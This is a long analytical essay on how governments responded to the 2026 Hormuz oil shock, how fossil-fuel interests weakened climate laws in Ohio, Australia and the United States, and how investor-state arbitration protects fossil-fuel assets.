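The closure of the Strait of Hormuz raised fuel prices without any decision by importing countries. Crude oil cost about $70 a barrel before the war, and physical cargoes briefly reached almost $150. *Iran war analysis* (Gabbatiss, 2026) counted 28 countries that had cut fuel taxes by early April and 17 that had capped prices. *The Energy Shock Is Testing Government Budgets* (Dabla-Norris, Mumssen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IMF had recorded nearly 900 measures of all kinds in about 170 countries by June.

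The IEA's *From Hormuz to the pump* (2026) compares the different choices rich countries made. The United States let prices rise, and by mid-May drivers were paying around 50% more than before the war. Japan gave fuel wholesalers another $5 billion to keep petrol below 170 yen a litre, and the price stayed at 169.5 yen throughout May. Germany, Italy and Spain cut fuel taxes, while France and Britain left theirs alone. Across Europe, the average cut in fuel duty was worth only about 3% of the pre-war pump price, so it cost governments revenue without helping drivers much.

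Only a quarter of the price support announced by 20 April was aimed at particular groups, the same share as for spending in the 2022 crisis, so governments seem to have learned little about targeting from that crisis. Speed may be part of the reason, because a finance ministry can cut a tax overnight, while building a register of poor households takes years. Britos and colleagues accept that broader help may be justified where unrest is a serious risk. But if many countries shield drivers from high prices at once, people keep using scarce oil and the world price rises further, which hurts countries that cannot afford subsidies.

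Price caps also cost more the longer a crisis lasts. The Atlantic Council's *The Strait of Hormuz closure forces a choice* described them as a bet that the strait would reopen quickly. An interim peace agreement in June brought crude prices down, but by mid-August tanker traffic had halted again, as Alashray, AlaaElDin and Pamuk reported in *Iran defiant on strait* (2026).

In September oil passed $100 a barrel. *Rising Fuel Prices Set Off Anger and Protests Around the World* (Cave, 2026), a *New York Times* article, describes the protests that followed. Syria's government raised fuel prices by up to 40%, and within hours crowds were blocking roads and burning tyres. Indonesia had based its budget on oil at around $70, and drivers in Makassar protested against rationing. Portuguese motorists drove slowly across Lisbon's main bridge, sounding their horns.

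EconoTimes' *Despite Recovery in Hormuz Oil Shipments, US Consumers Still Face Costs* (2026) reported in late November that tanker traffic through Hormuz was back to its pre-war level. Governments now have to withdraw the support, and Dabla-Norris and colleagues found that many supposedly temporary measures had no clear end date. Tanzania said in November that its subsidies would continue. Gabon faced a bill of $59 million for that month alone and was considering a price rise, according to The Rio Times' *Gabon Weighs Fuel Price Rise as Costs Climb* (2026). In the Central African Republic, hundreds of people marched against higher fuel prices and demanded the release of five activists detained after an earlier protest.

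## How fossil-fuel coalitions block and reverse climate policy

Street protests have stopped several attempts to raise fuel prices. Companies and unions with money or jobs at stake usually oppose climate policy more quietly, and often continue for years after a law has passed.

### Why incumbents have an advantage

In 2019 Ohio raised electricity bills to keep two unprofitable coal plants from the 1950s running. The charge was at most $1.50 a month for the average household, according to E&E News. That is at most $18 a year, which gave each household little reason to lobby against it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Ohio Lawmakers Pass Bill Ending Ratepayer Subsidies Of 2 Coal Plants* puts the total at nearly $400,000 a day, or about $145 million a year, and the money went to three utilities.

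A carbon price, by contrast, imposes large losses on a few owners and workers, while its benefits reach everyone in small amounts, including people not yet born. Either way, the small group has more reason to organise. On a 1.5°C path, 25 companies would bear about 40% of the losses on power plants.

Incumbents also have information that lawmakers need. FirstEnergy Solutions, a bankrupt power producer, wanted a subsidy for two nuclear plants in the same Ohio law. It said the plants were losing money but refused to release the figures, according to Greentech Media's *Ohio Passes Controversial Bill to Bail Out Nuclear and Coal Plants*. Supporters of the bill relied on an official cost analysis that left out customers' savings from the efficiency programmes the bill would end.

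Regulated power companies also have a steady income that they can use for politics. Regulators generally stop them from adding lobbying costs to customers' bills, but the same bills produce profits for shareholders, and the companies can spend those profits on lobbying. A solar installer in a competitive market has no comparably steady income.

In *Carbon Captured* (2020), a comparison of Norway, the United States and Australia, the political scientist Matto Mildenberger argues that polluting industries have "double representation". Employers have ties to parties of the right and industrial unions to parties of the left, so the industry has allies in government whoever wins. In 1997, for example, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries from new commitments or seriously harmed the American economy. A Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia and a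 Republican from Nebraska sponsored the resolution, and both business groups and the miners' union supported it.

Double representation does not always prevent a policy. Norway introduced a carbon tax in 1991, and the influence of heavy industry showed mainly in the exemptions that much of it received.

### How opponents weaken a law after it passes

Leah Stokes, another political scientist, studied clean-electricity laws in Texas, Kansas, Arizona and Ohio for *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020). She found that lawmakers often vote with little idea of what a law will do, which she calls the "fog of enactment". Ohio's legislature adopted a renewable energy standard in 2008 with only one vote against. Once such a law takes effect, power companies find out what it costs them. If they are still stronger than the new clean-energy industry, they can get the law weakened.

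Opponents of climate policy can work through legislatures, regulators, elections, advertising campaigns and the courts. Kansas lawmakers made their state's renewable standard voluntary in 2015. In Texas, large industrial customers fought a target for renewable power from sources other than wind, and regulators never made it binding. The parent company of Arizona's largest utility admitted in 2019 that it had put more than $10 million into groups active in the 2014 elections, which included a contest for seats on the commission that regulates the utility. In 2016 the US Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend President Obama's limits on power-plant emissions, and the limits never took effect.

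Stokes thinks opponents sometimes lose. Wind power in Texas grew so quickly that it gained allies among landowners and rural counties, and the state built long transmission lines to serve it. Her account predicts a race between the new industry and its opponents, although which side was ahead is easier to judge once the outcome is known.

### Ohio's House Bill 6

Ohio's opponents of renewable energy won a two-year freeze of the 2008 standard in 2014, but the governor vetoed an extension in 2016. In March 2017, companies linked to FirstEnergy, the parent of FirstEnergy Solutions, began paying $250,000 a quarter to Larry Householder, a Republican who wanted to become Speaker of the Ohio House, through a non-profit group that did not have to name its donors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Ohio House Speaker sentenced to 20 years in prison*, he and his allies took nearly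 $61 million in three years. They spent millions of it electing representatives who would support him.

House Bill 6 passed the Senate 19 to 12, according to LegiScan's *OH HB6* (2019), and the House 51 to 38. The governor signed it about two hours later. The law was to give the nuclear plants $150 million a year, and it cut the renewable standard from 12.5% of electricity to 8.5%. According to Dickinson Wright's *Ohio Enacts Sweeping Energy Legislation*, the annual efficiency requirements would end in 2020, the rest of the renewable standard in 2026, and the coal subsidy in 2030.

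Opponents tried to force a referendum. Householder's group spent heavily to stop them, and Matthew Borges, a former chair of the state Republican Party, paid a man $15,000 for information on how many signatures the opponents had collected. The referendum never reached the ballot. Had the nuclear subsidy lasted, it would have been worth about $1 billion, or roughly $16 for every dollar of bribes.

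The law had mixed effects on fossil fuels. Ohio's reactors were the state's largest source of carbon-free electricity, and gas and coal would have replaced most of their output if they had closed. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil and gas lobby, opposed the bill. Fossil-fuel companies often compete with one another, and a subsidy for one power plant can take customers from another.

The FBI arrested Householder in July 2020. The legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy the next year but kept the one for coal, according to Value the Markets' *Lawmakers pass energy bill ending Ohio ratepayer charges*. FirstEnergy agreed to pay a $230 million penalty. In 2023 a jury convicted Householder and Borges. Householder was sentenced to 20 years and Borges to five.

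FirstEnergy's former chief executive and its top lobbyist still face charges over $4.3 million the company paid to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became the state's chief utility regulator. ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026) reports that jurors deliberated for nine days without agreeing, and that a grand jury issued new charges in June. Defence lawyers say Randazzo, who died in 2024, was not yet a public official when he was paid and stole money meant for his clients, according to WYSU's *Former FirstEnergy executives indicted again on public corruption charges after mistrial* (2026).

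Exposing the bribery behind Ohio's House Bill 6 ended the law's coal subsidy but did not restore the clean-energy standards it had weakened. The subsidy lasted until 2025, two years after the convictions. The Senate voted unanimously to end it, the House agreed by 94 to 2, and WYSU's *Energy bill eliminating subsidies for two coal power plants* (2025) reports that the governor signed the bill in May. Kowalski's *Consequences continue as bill at center of Ohio utility corruption scandal* found that the clean-energy standards were still gutted five years after the law passed.

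### Australia's carbon price

In Australia, opponents of carbon pricing worked in public. In 2009 the Labor government agreed on an emissions trading scheme with Malcolm Turnbull, leader of the conservative Liberal Party. His party then voted, by a margin of one, to replace him with Tony Abbott, who opposed the scheme. The Senate rejected it the next day.

Labor tried again under Julia Gillard, who had told voters before the 2010 election that there would be no carbon tax under her government. She then lost her majority and needed the Greens, who insisted on one. The law passed in 2011 by 74 votes to 72 in the lower house and 36 to 32 in the Senate. From July 2012 about 350 large emitters paid A$23 a tonne. The government gave exporters free permits, paid the dirtiest coal plants, cut income tax and raised pensions.

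Opposition came from both of the directions Mildenberger describes, industry and unions. Industry associations planned an advertising campaign costing about A$10 million. The head of the Australian Workers' Union, which has great influence in the Labor Party, said the union would withdraw its support if the policy led to the loss of a single job. Abbott promised to repeal the "carbon tax" but let households keep most of the tax cuts and pension increases, so they had little to lose from repeal. He won 90 of 150 seats in 2013, and the Senate voted for repeal by 39 to 32 in July 2014.

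The carbon price had reduced emissions modestly. Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo (2014) estimated a cut of 11–17 million tonnes from the main electricity grid over two years, roughly 3–6% a year. The carbon price also raised household electricity prices by about 10%. Grid emissions began rising again after the repeal.

Some institutions survived because Abbott lacked a Senate majority. Clive Palmer, a mining magnate whose party held the deciding votes, supported repealing the carbon price but opposed abolishing the public bank that lends to clean-energy projects. Abbott's government also set emission limits for large industrial sites, but they were too loose to constrain most sites. In 2023 a new Labor government tightened these limits instead of designing a new scheme, so Australia again has a form of carbon pricing.

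### Did new industries defend the American tax credits?

A more hopeful theory is that climate policy can create its own defenders. A law pays people to build something, and they then lobby to keep the law, a process political scientists call policy feedback. World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* cites research suggesting that support for wind and solar power has created groups that later pressed for stronger climate policy.

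The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make their parts. No Republican in Congress voted for it. By August 2024, according to the business group E2, 85% of the investment that companies had announced was in districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending energy tax credits.

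Four months later Congress cut the credits as part of a much larger budget law. The vice-president broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate, and the House passed the final bill by 218 to 214. Only two House Republicans voted against it, so at least 19 of the 21 who had signed the letter voted for the cuts.

The tax credit for buying an electric car, worth up to $7,500, ended at the end of September 2025, and the credit for home solar panels ended at the end of that year. Wind and solar developers had until 4 July 2026 to start construction. Projects started after that date must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for a tax credit.

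But batteries, nuclear plants and geothermal plants kept their credits into the 2030s. Factories making solar parts and batteries kept most of theirs, with new restrictions on Chinese involvement. Credits for carbon capture and biofuels survived, and Congress added one for coal used in steelmaking. Nuclear operators, oil companies and corn farmers had lobbied in Washington for decades, so these results fit a theory of organised influence better than one based on where investment went. The battery and geothermal credits fit that theory less well, since both industries are fairly new.

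Iowa's wind industry did win some concessions. Wind supplies around 60% of Iowa's electricity, and the state's two Republican senators joined Lisa Murkowski of Alaska in seeking easier terms for wind and solar developers. An earlier House version would have given developers 60 days to start construction. The final law gave them a year and left out a new tax on their projects that the Senate had considered. All three senators voted for the bill after these changes.

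Feedback therefore softened the cuts but did not stop them. The 2022 law was less than three years old, and many of the factories were still planned or under construction, with few permanent workers. Wind and solar farms already in operation kept their credits, so their owners had less reason to fight for future developers' credits. A Republican who voted no to save a local factory would also have been opposing President Trump and more than $4 trillion in tax cuts.

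American policy reversals are likely to have a large effect on emissions. Tandon and Keating's *UNEP: New country climate plans 'barely move needle'* (2025) reports that the UN's 2025 assessment raised its projection of American emissions in 2030 by a billion tonnes, mainly because of these reversals. Lower projections for China and several other countries outweighed the increase. American emissions should still fall, but much more slowly.

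### Why Germany's defenders did better

In 1997, the German government proposed cutting the feed-in tariff, the set price that a 1990 law required utilities to pay for renewable power. Metalworkers, farmers and church groups joined environmentalists in protest, and the proposal narrowly failed. A stronger law in 2000 guaranteed payments for 20 years.

The German coalition had had longer to develop than the American one. Public money had supported solar research and demonstration projects before there was much of a market. Ownership of renewable energy was also unusually widespread. By 2012 private citizens and farmers owned about half of the country's renewable capacity, so a cut directly threatened voters in many constituencies.

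Who paid for each policy may have mattered as much. German customers financed the tariff through a surcharge on their bills until 2022, so abolishing it would not have freed any government money. The American credits reduced federal revenue, and cutting them saved about half a trillion dollars over ten years, which helped pay for other tax cuts.

Germany's supporters of renewable energy could not prevent every cut. The surcharge that funded renewable power tripled between 2010 and 2014, to more than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. The government sharply cut payments for new solar plants and later made most large projects compete in auctions. Plants already running kept their guaranteed price, whereas Spain cut support for existing plants too.

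### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The Trump administration has also attacked the legal basis for American climate regulation. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to limit emissions from new vehicles. The agency repealed this endangerment finding and the vehicle limits in February 2026. On 14 September it repealed the 2024 carbon standards for power plants and proposed removing all the others (Jones, 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*).

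A new president needs Congress to restore tax credits but not to replace an ordinary EPA rule. This repeal is meant to be harder to undo. The EPA now argues that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over greenhouse gases, and if the courts agree, a future administration would need a new law to regulate them.

About 20 states, several large cities and many environmental groups have challenged the February repeal in a federal appeals court in Washington. On 29 July most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case while the EPA redid part of its analysis, according to Menton (2026), a critic of the challenge, in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. In mid-August the court still had no schedule for arguments on the merits, a delay criticized in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026). The power-plant repeal faces separate lawsuits. A lawsuit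 does not by itself suspend a federal rule, so the repeals apply unless a court orders otherwise.

The EPA now denies that it has authority over greenhouse gases, which is awkward for oil companies. Boulder, Colorado, is suing several of them for billions of dollars over climate damage, and the Supreme Court scheduled arguments in the case for October. The companies and the Justice Department say the lawsuit intrudes on the EPA's authority. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback*, quotes a climate lawyer who thinks the EPA's denial weakens their argument. Federal regulation, which many of the companies fought, may also have been protecting them from dozens of such lawsuits.

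### From Dubai to Antalya

Countries at the UN climate talks failed to agree on a voting rule in 1992, so they decide by consensus, and an oil exporter can block a decision. *A Fossil Fuel Phaseout?* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, blames a coalition of fossil-fuel producers for that failure and says consensus lets them delete ambitious proposals indefinitely. The first summit to call on all countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels" was COP28 in Dubai in 2023, and it did not specify how.

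At COP30 in Brazil two years later, more than 80 countries asked for a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels (85 according to Dunne's *What is in the global ‘roadmap’ for transitioning away from fossil fuels?* (2026), 88 according to IISD's *COP 30 Outcome*). An informal list named 84 opponents, but it contained errors and the real number was probably smaller. When Brazil circulated texts with no roadmap, at least 29 parties protested in a letter, according to The Global Observatory's *The Path to Transitioning away from Fossil Fuels after COP30* (2025). The final decision still left the roadmap out, and Brazil promised to write one itself.

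Supporters then met without the countries that had blocked them. In April 2026, Colombia, a large coal exporter, and the Netherlands hosted ministers and envoys from 57 countries in Santa Marta for informal talks, mostly about practical obstacles. Brazil's roadmap followed in early November. Countries do not have to respond to it, but it asks each one to assess how much it depends on fossil fuels and how ready it is to move away from them, and then to choose its own measures. The process is due to end by 2033.

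COP31, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without an overall political agreement, the first COP to do so since 2009. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says Saudi Arabia, other oil exporters and Russia blocked any mention of fossil fuels, and more than 130 parties refused to accept a text that didn't mention them. The draft gave a large role to capturing and removing carbon dioxide, which some saw as a way to keep burning fossil fuels.

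Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blame the European Union for threatening to walk out, and say negotiating groups with more than 100 developing countries did not support the roadmap. Many of these countries would have accepted the text despite its weak promises on finance, and some called it hypocritical for Europe to buy African gas while demanding a phase-out. The UN climate convention has 198 parties, so if one side had 130 and the other 100, at least 32 were counted on both sides. Some countries probably disagreed with their own negotiating group, and neither total is a reliable count of support.

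Both sides used a veto in Antalya, but the result suits exporters better because without a new agreement they can carry on as before. Countries can instead act in smaller groups. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries signed a pledge for electricity to supply 35% of the world's final energy use by 2035, though the pledge does not require the electricity to be clean.

### Did voters want these reversals?

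Politicians may simply have done what voters asked. Australia is the strongest example. Abbott had made the carbon price a central issue, and 63% of Australians opposed it in a 2012 poll by the Lowy Institute, a think-tank. The election was not only about climate policy, since Labor had also spent three years fighting over its leadership, but voters knew that electing Abbott meant repeal.

Climate policy can lose votes even without fossil-fuel companies stirring up opposition. In her 2016 article *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, Stokes studied Ontario, where the provincial government had taken away local councils' power to block wind farms. She found that the governing party lost 4–10% of the vote in areas within three kilometres of a turbine or a planned one.

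In Ohio, by contrast, a poll by the state branch of the American Petroleum Institute found that 70% of voters opposed House Bill 6, including 73% of Republicans. The pollster wanted the bill to fail, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But Householder's allies went to great lengths to prevent a referendum on the bill, which would have made little sense if they had expected to win.

The American cuts of 2025 are harder to classify. Trump had promised to end what he called the "green new scam", but he won the election mostly on other issues. Many voters knew little about the credits, which left representatives free to follow their party. Representatives may also have misread their voters. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed senior congressional staff, who often misjudged what constituents wanted, including on carbon limits. Staff with more contact with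 business groups made larger errors.

Voters also respond to whether a policy is already in place, as they did with Stockholm's congestion charge. In Washington State, 59% voted against a carbon tax in 2016 and 57% against a carbon fee in 2018, after oil companies had spent more than $30 million opposing the fee. The legislature then created a carbon market without a referendum. In 2024, less than two years after the market began, 62% voted to keep it. This time BP supported the policy, so we can't tell from the vote whether the public had changed its mind or the opposition had lost some of its funding.

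## Investment treaties that protect fossil-fuel assets

A foreign company that loses a fight over climate policy in parliament and in the national courts may still be able to claim compensation from the government through arbitration, a process called investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS). More than 2,600 trade and investment agreements provide for ISDS, according to *ISDS vs. the Climate*, a report for campaign groups by Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe. If the investor wins, taxpayers bear the loss, but tribunals rarely order a government to reopen a mine or repeal a law.

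### How a claim works

Arbitration normally requires both sides to agree, but under an investment treaty the government consents in advance and the investor accepts by filing a claim. The investor has to be foreign, but a large company can often qualify by choosing which subsidiary files. Clive Palmer, the mining magnate whose party helped repeal Australia's carbon price, registered his company in Singapore and claimed A$420 billion from Australia in four cases. AFTINET (2026), an Australian campaign group, reports that the first tribunal found he was not a Singaporean investor and ordered him to pay A$13.6 million in costs. He is still claiming A$120 billion over coal projects that a Queensland court turned down.

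The investor then has to show that the government broke the treaty. One common claim is expropriation. This can be direct, as when a state seizes an oilfield, or indirect, as when a new rule destroys most of an asset's value even though the investor still owns it. The other common claim is that the government denied the investor "fair and equitable treatment". Tribunals generally take this to forbid arbitrary decisions and broken promises, but they disagree about how far it protects an investor who simply expected the law to stay the same.

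Cases under these treaties move slowly. ExxonMobil filed one against the Netherlands through a Belgian subsidiary on 30 September 2024. It used the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1990s agreement that protects energy investments. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank, registered the case three weeks later, but the three arbitrators were not in place until July 2025. The arbitrators agreed in ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2026) to decide first whether the Netherlands had broken the treaty and only then how much it might owe.

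More than 150 countries have promised to enforce an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of their own courts, so an investor who wins can try to seize the state's commercial property abroad. The losing side can ask a new committee of three to annul the award, but only on narrow grounds such as an improperly formed tribunal, a serious breach of procedure or a failure to give reasons. The committee can't annul an award just because the tribunal misread the law or overvalued an oilfield.

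### Why compensation can exceed the money spent

The Energy Charter Treaty sets no remedy for unfair treatment, so ExxonMobil argues that the general rule of international law applies. Under that rule, a state that breaks its obligations must make "full reparation", which means putting the investor where it would have been without the breach. For a profitable project, full reparation includes profits the investor had not yet earned.

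Suppose a company has spent $40 million exploring an offshore field when the government bans drilling. It would have spent another $150 million on construction and then earned $60 million a year for 15 years. At a discount rate of 10%, 15 years of profit are worth about 7.6 times one year's profit, so the project's value was

(60 × 7.6) − 150 ≈ $306 million

That is more than seven times what the company spent. If the tribunal rules seven years later and adds compound interest at 5%, the award comes to about $430 million.

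The result depends heavily on the forecast. If the company would have earned $40 million a year instead of $60 million, the project's value falls by half, to $154 million. It also falls by half if the tribunal thinks the company had only a 50% chance of getting its permits.

Some tribunals refuse to rely on such forecasts for a project that has never operated. In 2017 one awarded the Canadian company Bear Creek $18 million, roughly what it had spent on a silver mine it had not built in Peru. The company had claimed more than $500 million. But two years later another tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay nearly $6 billion, including interest, over an unbuilt copper mine on which the investors had spent less than $250 million.

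An investment treaty covers only losses that a government causes by breaking it. If an oilfield loses value because drivers elsewhere buy electric cars, its owner has no claim. Much of the $1.4 trillion in stranded oil and gas profits that Semieniuk et al. estimated would therefore fall outside these treaties.

### How the main cases have turned out

| Case | Measure | Sum at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
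| Rockhopper v. Italy | Ban on oil drilling near the coast, 2015–16 | About €190 million plus interest | Investor won in 2022; a committee annulled the award in 2025 |
| RWE v. Netherlands | Ban on coal power from 2030 | €1.4 billion | RWE withdrew |
| Uniper v. Netherlands | Same ban | Reportedly about €1 billion | Uniper withdrew |
| Westmoreland v. Canada | Alberta's coal phase-out by 2030 | About C$470 million at first | Failed in 2022; a renewed claim failed in 2024 |
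| TC Energy v. United States | Cancelled permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline, 2021 | $15 billion | Failed on jurisdiction in 2024 |
| Ascent v. Slovenia | Rules on a gas field, including a 2022 fracking ban | More than €500 million | Failed in July 2026 |
| ExxonMobil v. Netherlands | Charges for earthquake damage from the Groningen gas field | Part of €3.96 billion | Pending |
| Woodhouse v. United Kingdom | Quashed permission for a coal mine in Cumbria, 2024 | Not public | Pending |

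Rockhopper, a British company, had bought the company that owned the Italian oilfield for about £29 million in 2014, so the award was several times the purchase price. The committee annulled the award because one arbitrator had not disclosed his involvement in earlier criminal proceedings in Italy. The reason for the annulment was unrelated to the drilling ban or the valuation, and Rockhopper said it would resubmit the case to a new tribunal.

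None of these investors currently holds a valid award, but that should reassure governments only to a limited extent. Westmoreland's first claim failed because the company had reorganised in bankruptcy and the new owner had not held the mines when Alberta acted. The tribunal therefore never decided whether it was fair for Alberta to compensate power companies but not Westmoreland. TC Energy lost because the North American Free Trade Agreement had already expired when President Biden cancelled its permit. Uniper agreed to drop its case as a condition of a German government bailout. RWE dropped its case after Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2023 that EU investors could not bring such cases against EU states.

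The Slovenian case is better evidence that a government can defend an environmental rule on its merits. According to Ascent Resources' *ICSID Tribunal issues Final Award*, the tribunal accepted jurisdiction over all the claims, then unanimously rejected them and ordered the company to pay Slovenia €3 million towards its costs.

ExxonMobil's case against the Netherlands over the Groningen gas field is a dispute about who pays for earthquake damage, according to the tribunal's order. IISD's *Fossil Fuel Giants Challenge the Netherlands Over Groningen Gas Field Closure* instead presents it, as is often done, as a demand for profits lost when the Netherlands closed the field early. The government compensates residents and bills NAM, the joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil that ran the field. NAM has paid €3.96 billion under protest. ExxonMobil argues that the charges include payments for damage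 the gas extraction probably did not cause. The tribunal has refused to stop further charges but told the Netherlands to suspend a case in the Belgian courts that challenged the arbitration.

Shell and ExxonMobil are claiming lost profits in a separate arbitration, which they brought under a 2018 contract with the Dutch state. Verbeek (2026) writes in *Aftershock in Groningen* that the companies demanded up to €3 billion, including €1.8 billion for lost revenue, and that the government offered about €300 million. A ruling is unlikely before 2028. In December 2025, Shell also filed a treaty claim over the closure.

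### Twenty more years of protection

Many investment treaties have a sunset clause, which keeps protecting existing investments for a period after a country leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty's clause lasts 20 years. Italy left at the start of 2016 and refused Rockhopper's permit within weeks, but the company could still sue. According to IISD's *Overview of Recent Fossil Fuel Arbitration Cases Under the Energy Charter Treaty*, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Luxembourg later announced that they would leave too. The EU's withdrawal took effect on 28 June 2025.

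Because the Netherlands left this treaty, a gas field developed there in 2027 has no protection under it. Fields that investors already owned when the country left remain protected until 2045, five years before the EU aims to reach net-zero emissions.

EU countries have tried to end the treaty's protection sooner among themselves. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Komstroy* that EU investors could not use the treaty against EU states. A later agreement, described in EconoTimes' *ExxonMobil Affiliates Challenge EU Carbon-Storage Rule Under Energy Charter Treaty* (2026), declares that the treaty cannot be a basis for such cases. Arbitrators do not have to follow the court, and Aceris Law's *What Options Remain for Investor-State Arbitration Under the ECT?* (2026) notes that far from all tribunals have welcomed the ruling. Courts inside the EU should refuse to enforce the resulting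 awards, but American, British or Australian courts may enforce them.

Investors from outside the EU still have the full 20 years of protection. In 2026, ExxonMobil subsidiaries in Belgium, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom challenged an EU law that requires 44 oil and gas producers to provide underground storage for carbon dioxide. Duurzaamnieuws' *Waarom ExxonMobil de EU aanklaagt, en waarom juristen alarm slaan* (2026) explains that the British subsidiary matters most because it has not been an EU investor since Brexit. ExxonMobil says there is no business case yet for capturing and moving the carbon dioxide. Colliander's *ExxonMobil tar strid mot EU:s koldioxidkrav* (2026) reports that the company has filed a confidential request for arbitration and asked for the rule to be suspended in the meantime.

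Twelve producers had already challenged the same law in the EU's own court in 2025. Local companies can bring such a challenge, but only foreign ones can also seek compensation under the treaty.

### Sums claimed and sums awarded

In November 2026 two campaign groups, Global Justice Now and PowerShift, calculated from UN data that fossil-fuel investors had claimed $443.8 billion in treaty cases (Common Dreams, *As Fossil Fuel ISDS Claims Hit $443 Billion*, 2026). *Fossil Fuel Giants Have Sued States for Over $443 Billion* (Conley, 2026) reports that investors of all kinds had claimed $1.177 trillion in 987 cases.

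These figures are the amounts investors demanded, and an investor can demand almost anything. Palmer's three coal claims come to roughly US$80 billion. If the campaigners included them, he alone accounts for more than a sixth of the fossil-fuel total.

Awards are much smaller. The research institute IIED (2023) counted at least $82.8 billion granted to fossil-fuel companies, of which more than $74 billion came from awards and the rest from settlements. Three 2014 awards against Russia, worth $50 billion, probably make up about two thirds of the award money. They were for destroying the oil company Yukos through tax demands and forced sales. Most of the money granted so far therefore has little to do with climate policy, and because Russia has refused to pay, governments have paid less than the total suggests. IIED's figure is also an undercount, because many awards and settlements are secret.

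Future claims could be larger. In a 2022 article in *Science*, Kyla Tienhaara and colleagues estimated that governments could face up to $340 billion in claims from oil and gas investors if they cancelled projects to keep warming to 1.5°C. They looked at projects that had not yet started producing, including some under construction, and found that treaties protected about a fifth of the projects in their data. The $340 billion is an upper limit on these claims, not a forecast of what governments will pay. It assumes high fuel prices and that every protected investor claims the full value of its expected profits. The estimate leaves out coal mines, pipelines and power plants.

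### Do threats of arbitration deter governments?

Critics worry most about regulatory chill, in which a government weakens, delays or abandons a policy because it fears a claim. A government can have good reason to hesitate even if it expects to win. Suppose the ministry in the earlier example, which wants to ban drilling, puts its chance of losing at 30% and its legal costs at $5 million. Its expected cost is 0.3 × $306 million + $5 million, or about $97 million, and a small country may be unable to risk losing the full $306 million.

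Some ministers have said compensation affected their decisions. In 2021 New Zealand's climate minister, James Shaw, said investment treaties were one reason the country could not become a full member of an alliance of governments ending oil and gas production. Denmark's climate minister said that stopping production before 2050 would have required very expensive compensation.

The Dutch parliamentary inquiry into Groningen provides more detailed evidence, because it questioned officials under oath. Officials had feared from the outset that cutting production would lead to arbitration, and the companies at times threatened it. In 2018 the government gave the companies a larger share of revenues, and in return they dropped any claim to the gas left in the ground. But the arbitration clause that worried officials was in a 1963 contract, so leaving every investment treaty would not have removed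 this threat. The state also had its own strong reason to keep extracting gas, because it had earned €364 billion from the field, compared with €65 billion for the companies.

The inquiry also found that arbitration could suit ministers. A sum set by an arbitrator is easier to defend in parliament than one negotiated by the cabinet. A minister reluctant to act could similarly blame a treaty, so public statements about treaties deterring governments from acting do not establish whether they did.

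Timing can also mislead, because a government that gives an investor what it wants after a threat or claim may have had other reasons. In 2017, France planned to stop renewing oil and gas permits, and the Canadian company Vermilion warned that this could breach the Energy Charter Treaty. The final law allowed renewals until 2040. However, France's Council of State, which advises the government on draft laws, had also raised objections based on property rights, and these might have been enough to change the law. TC Energy made its first $15 billion claim over Keystone XL in 2016 and dropped it after President Trump approved the pipeline the next year, but Trump had wanted the pipeline anyway.

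If a threat of arbitration stops a government from passing a law, there is no case to study, and the only record may be a private letter. IIED's *Fossil fuel companies rake in $80 billion of taxpayers' money* notes that its totals exclude deals that governments made under such threats. Researchers can more easily observe governments that went ahead, such as the Netherlands, which banned coal power despite Uniper's warnings. Germany reduced the risk by having its lignite companies waive arbitration claims in the contract that compensated them. The risk of arbitration has probably affected the timing and terms of some policies, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often.

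### The case for the treaties, and Spain's solar farms

Defenders of investment treaties argue that the treaties make countries safer to invest in. An investor in a power plant spends most of the money before earning anything, and a government can change the rules once it is too late for the investor to pull out. Wind and solar farms are especially exposed to this risk because they need no fuel, so nearly all their lifetime costs come at the start.

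Spain's experience shows that the danger is real. In 2007 it offered solar farms a generous fixed price for their electricity, and investors built far more than the government had planned for. The subsidies added to the electricity system's deficit, which exceeded €20 billion. Between 2010 and 2014 Spain cut the payments, including those to plants already running, and foreign investors filed around 50 claims under the Energy Charter Treaty. Investors have won most of the decided cases, though a committee annulled one award of €128 million because an arbitrator had not disclosed his links with an expert witness.

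Spain has mostly refused to pay the awards, and the European Commission says that paying them would be an illegal subsidy. Investors have therefore tried to collect through courts elsewhere or sold their awards to firms that do this. Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute* reports that an American judge ordered Spain to pay Blasket more than €106 million on an award first won by the Japanese company Eurus Energy.

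UNCTAD (2025), the UN's trade and development body, counts at least 249 investment-treaty cases over fossil fuels and 129 over renewable energy worldwide. These treaties can also protect clean investments, but fossil-fuel companies had more assets to protect when most of the treaties came into force.

It is less clear that the treaties attract much investment. Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki (2021) combined the results of 74 studies and found an effect close to zero. Brazil has no treaty in force that lets foreign investors sue it in this way, but it has attracted a lot of foreign investment in wind and solar power. A treaty may matter more in a country with weak courts.

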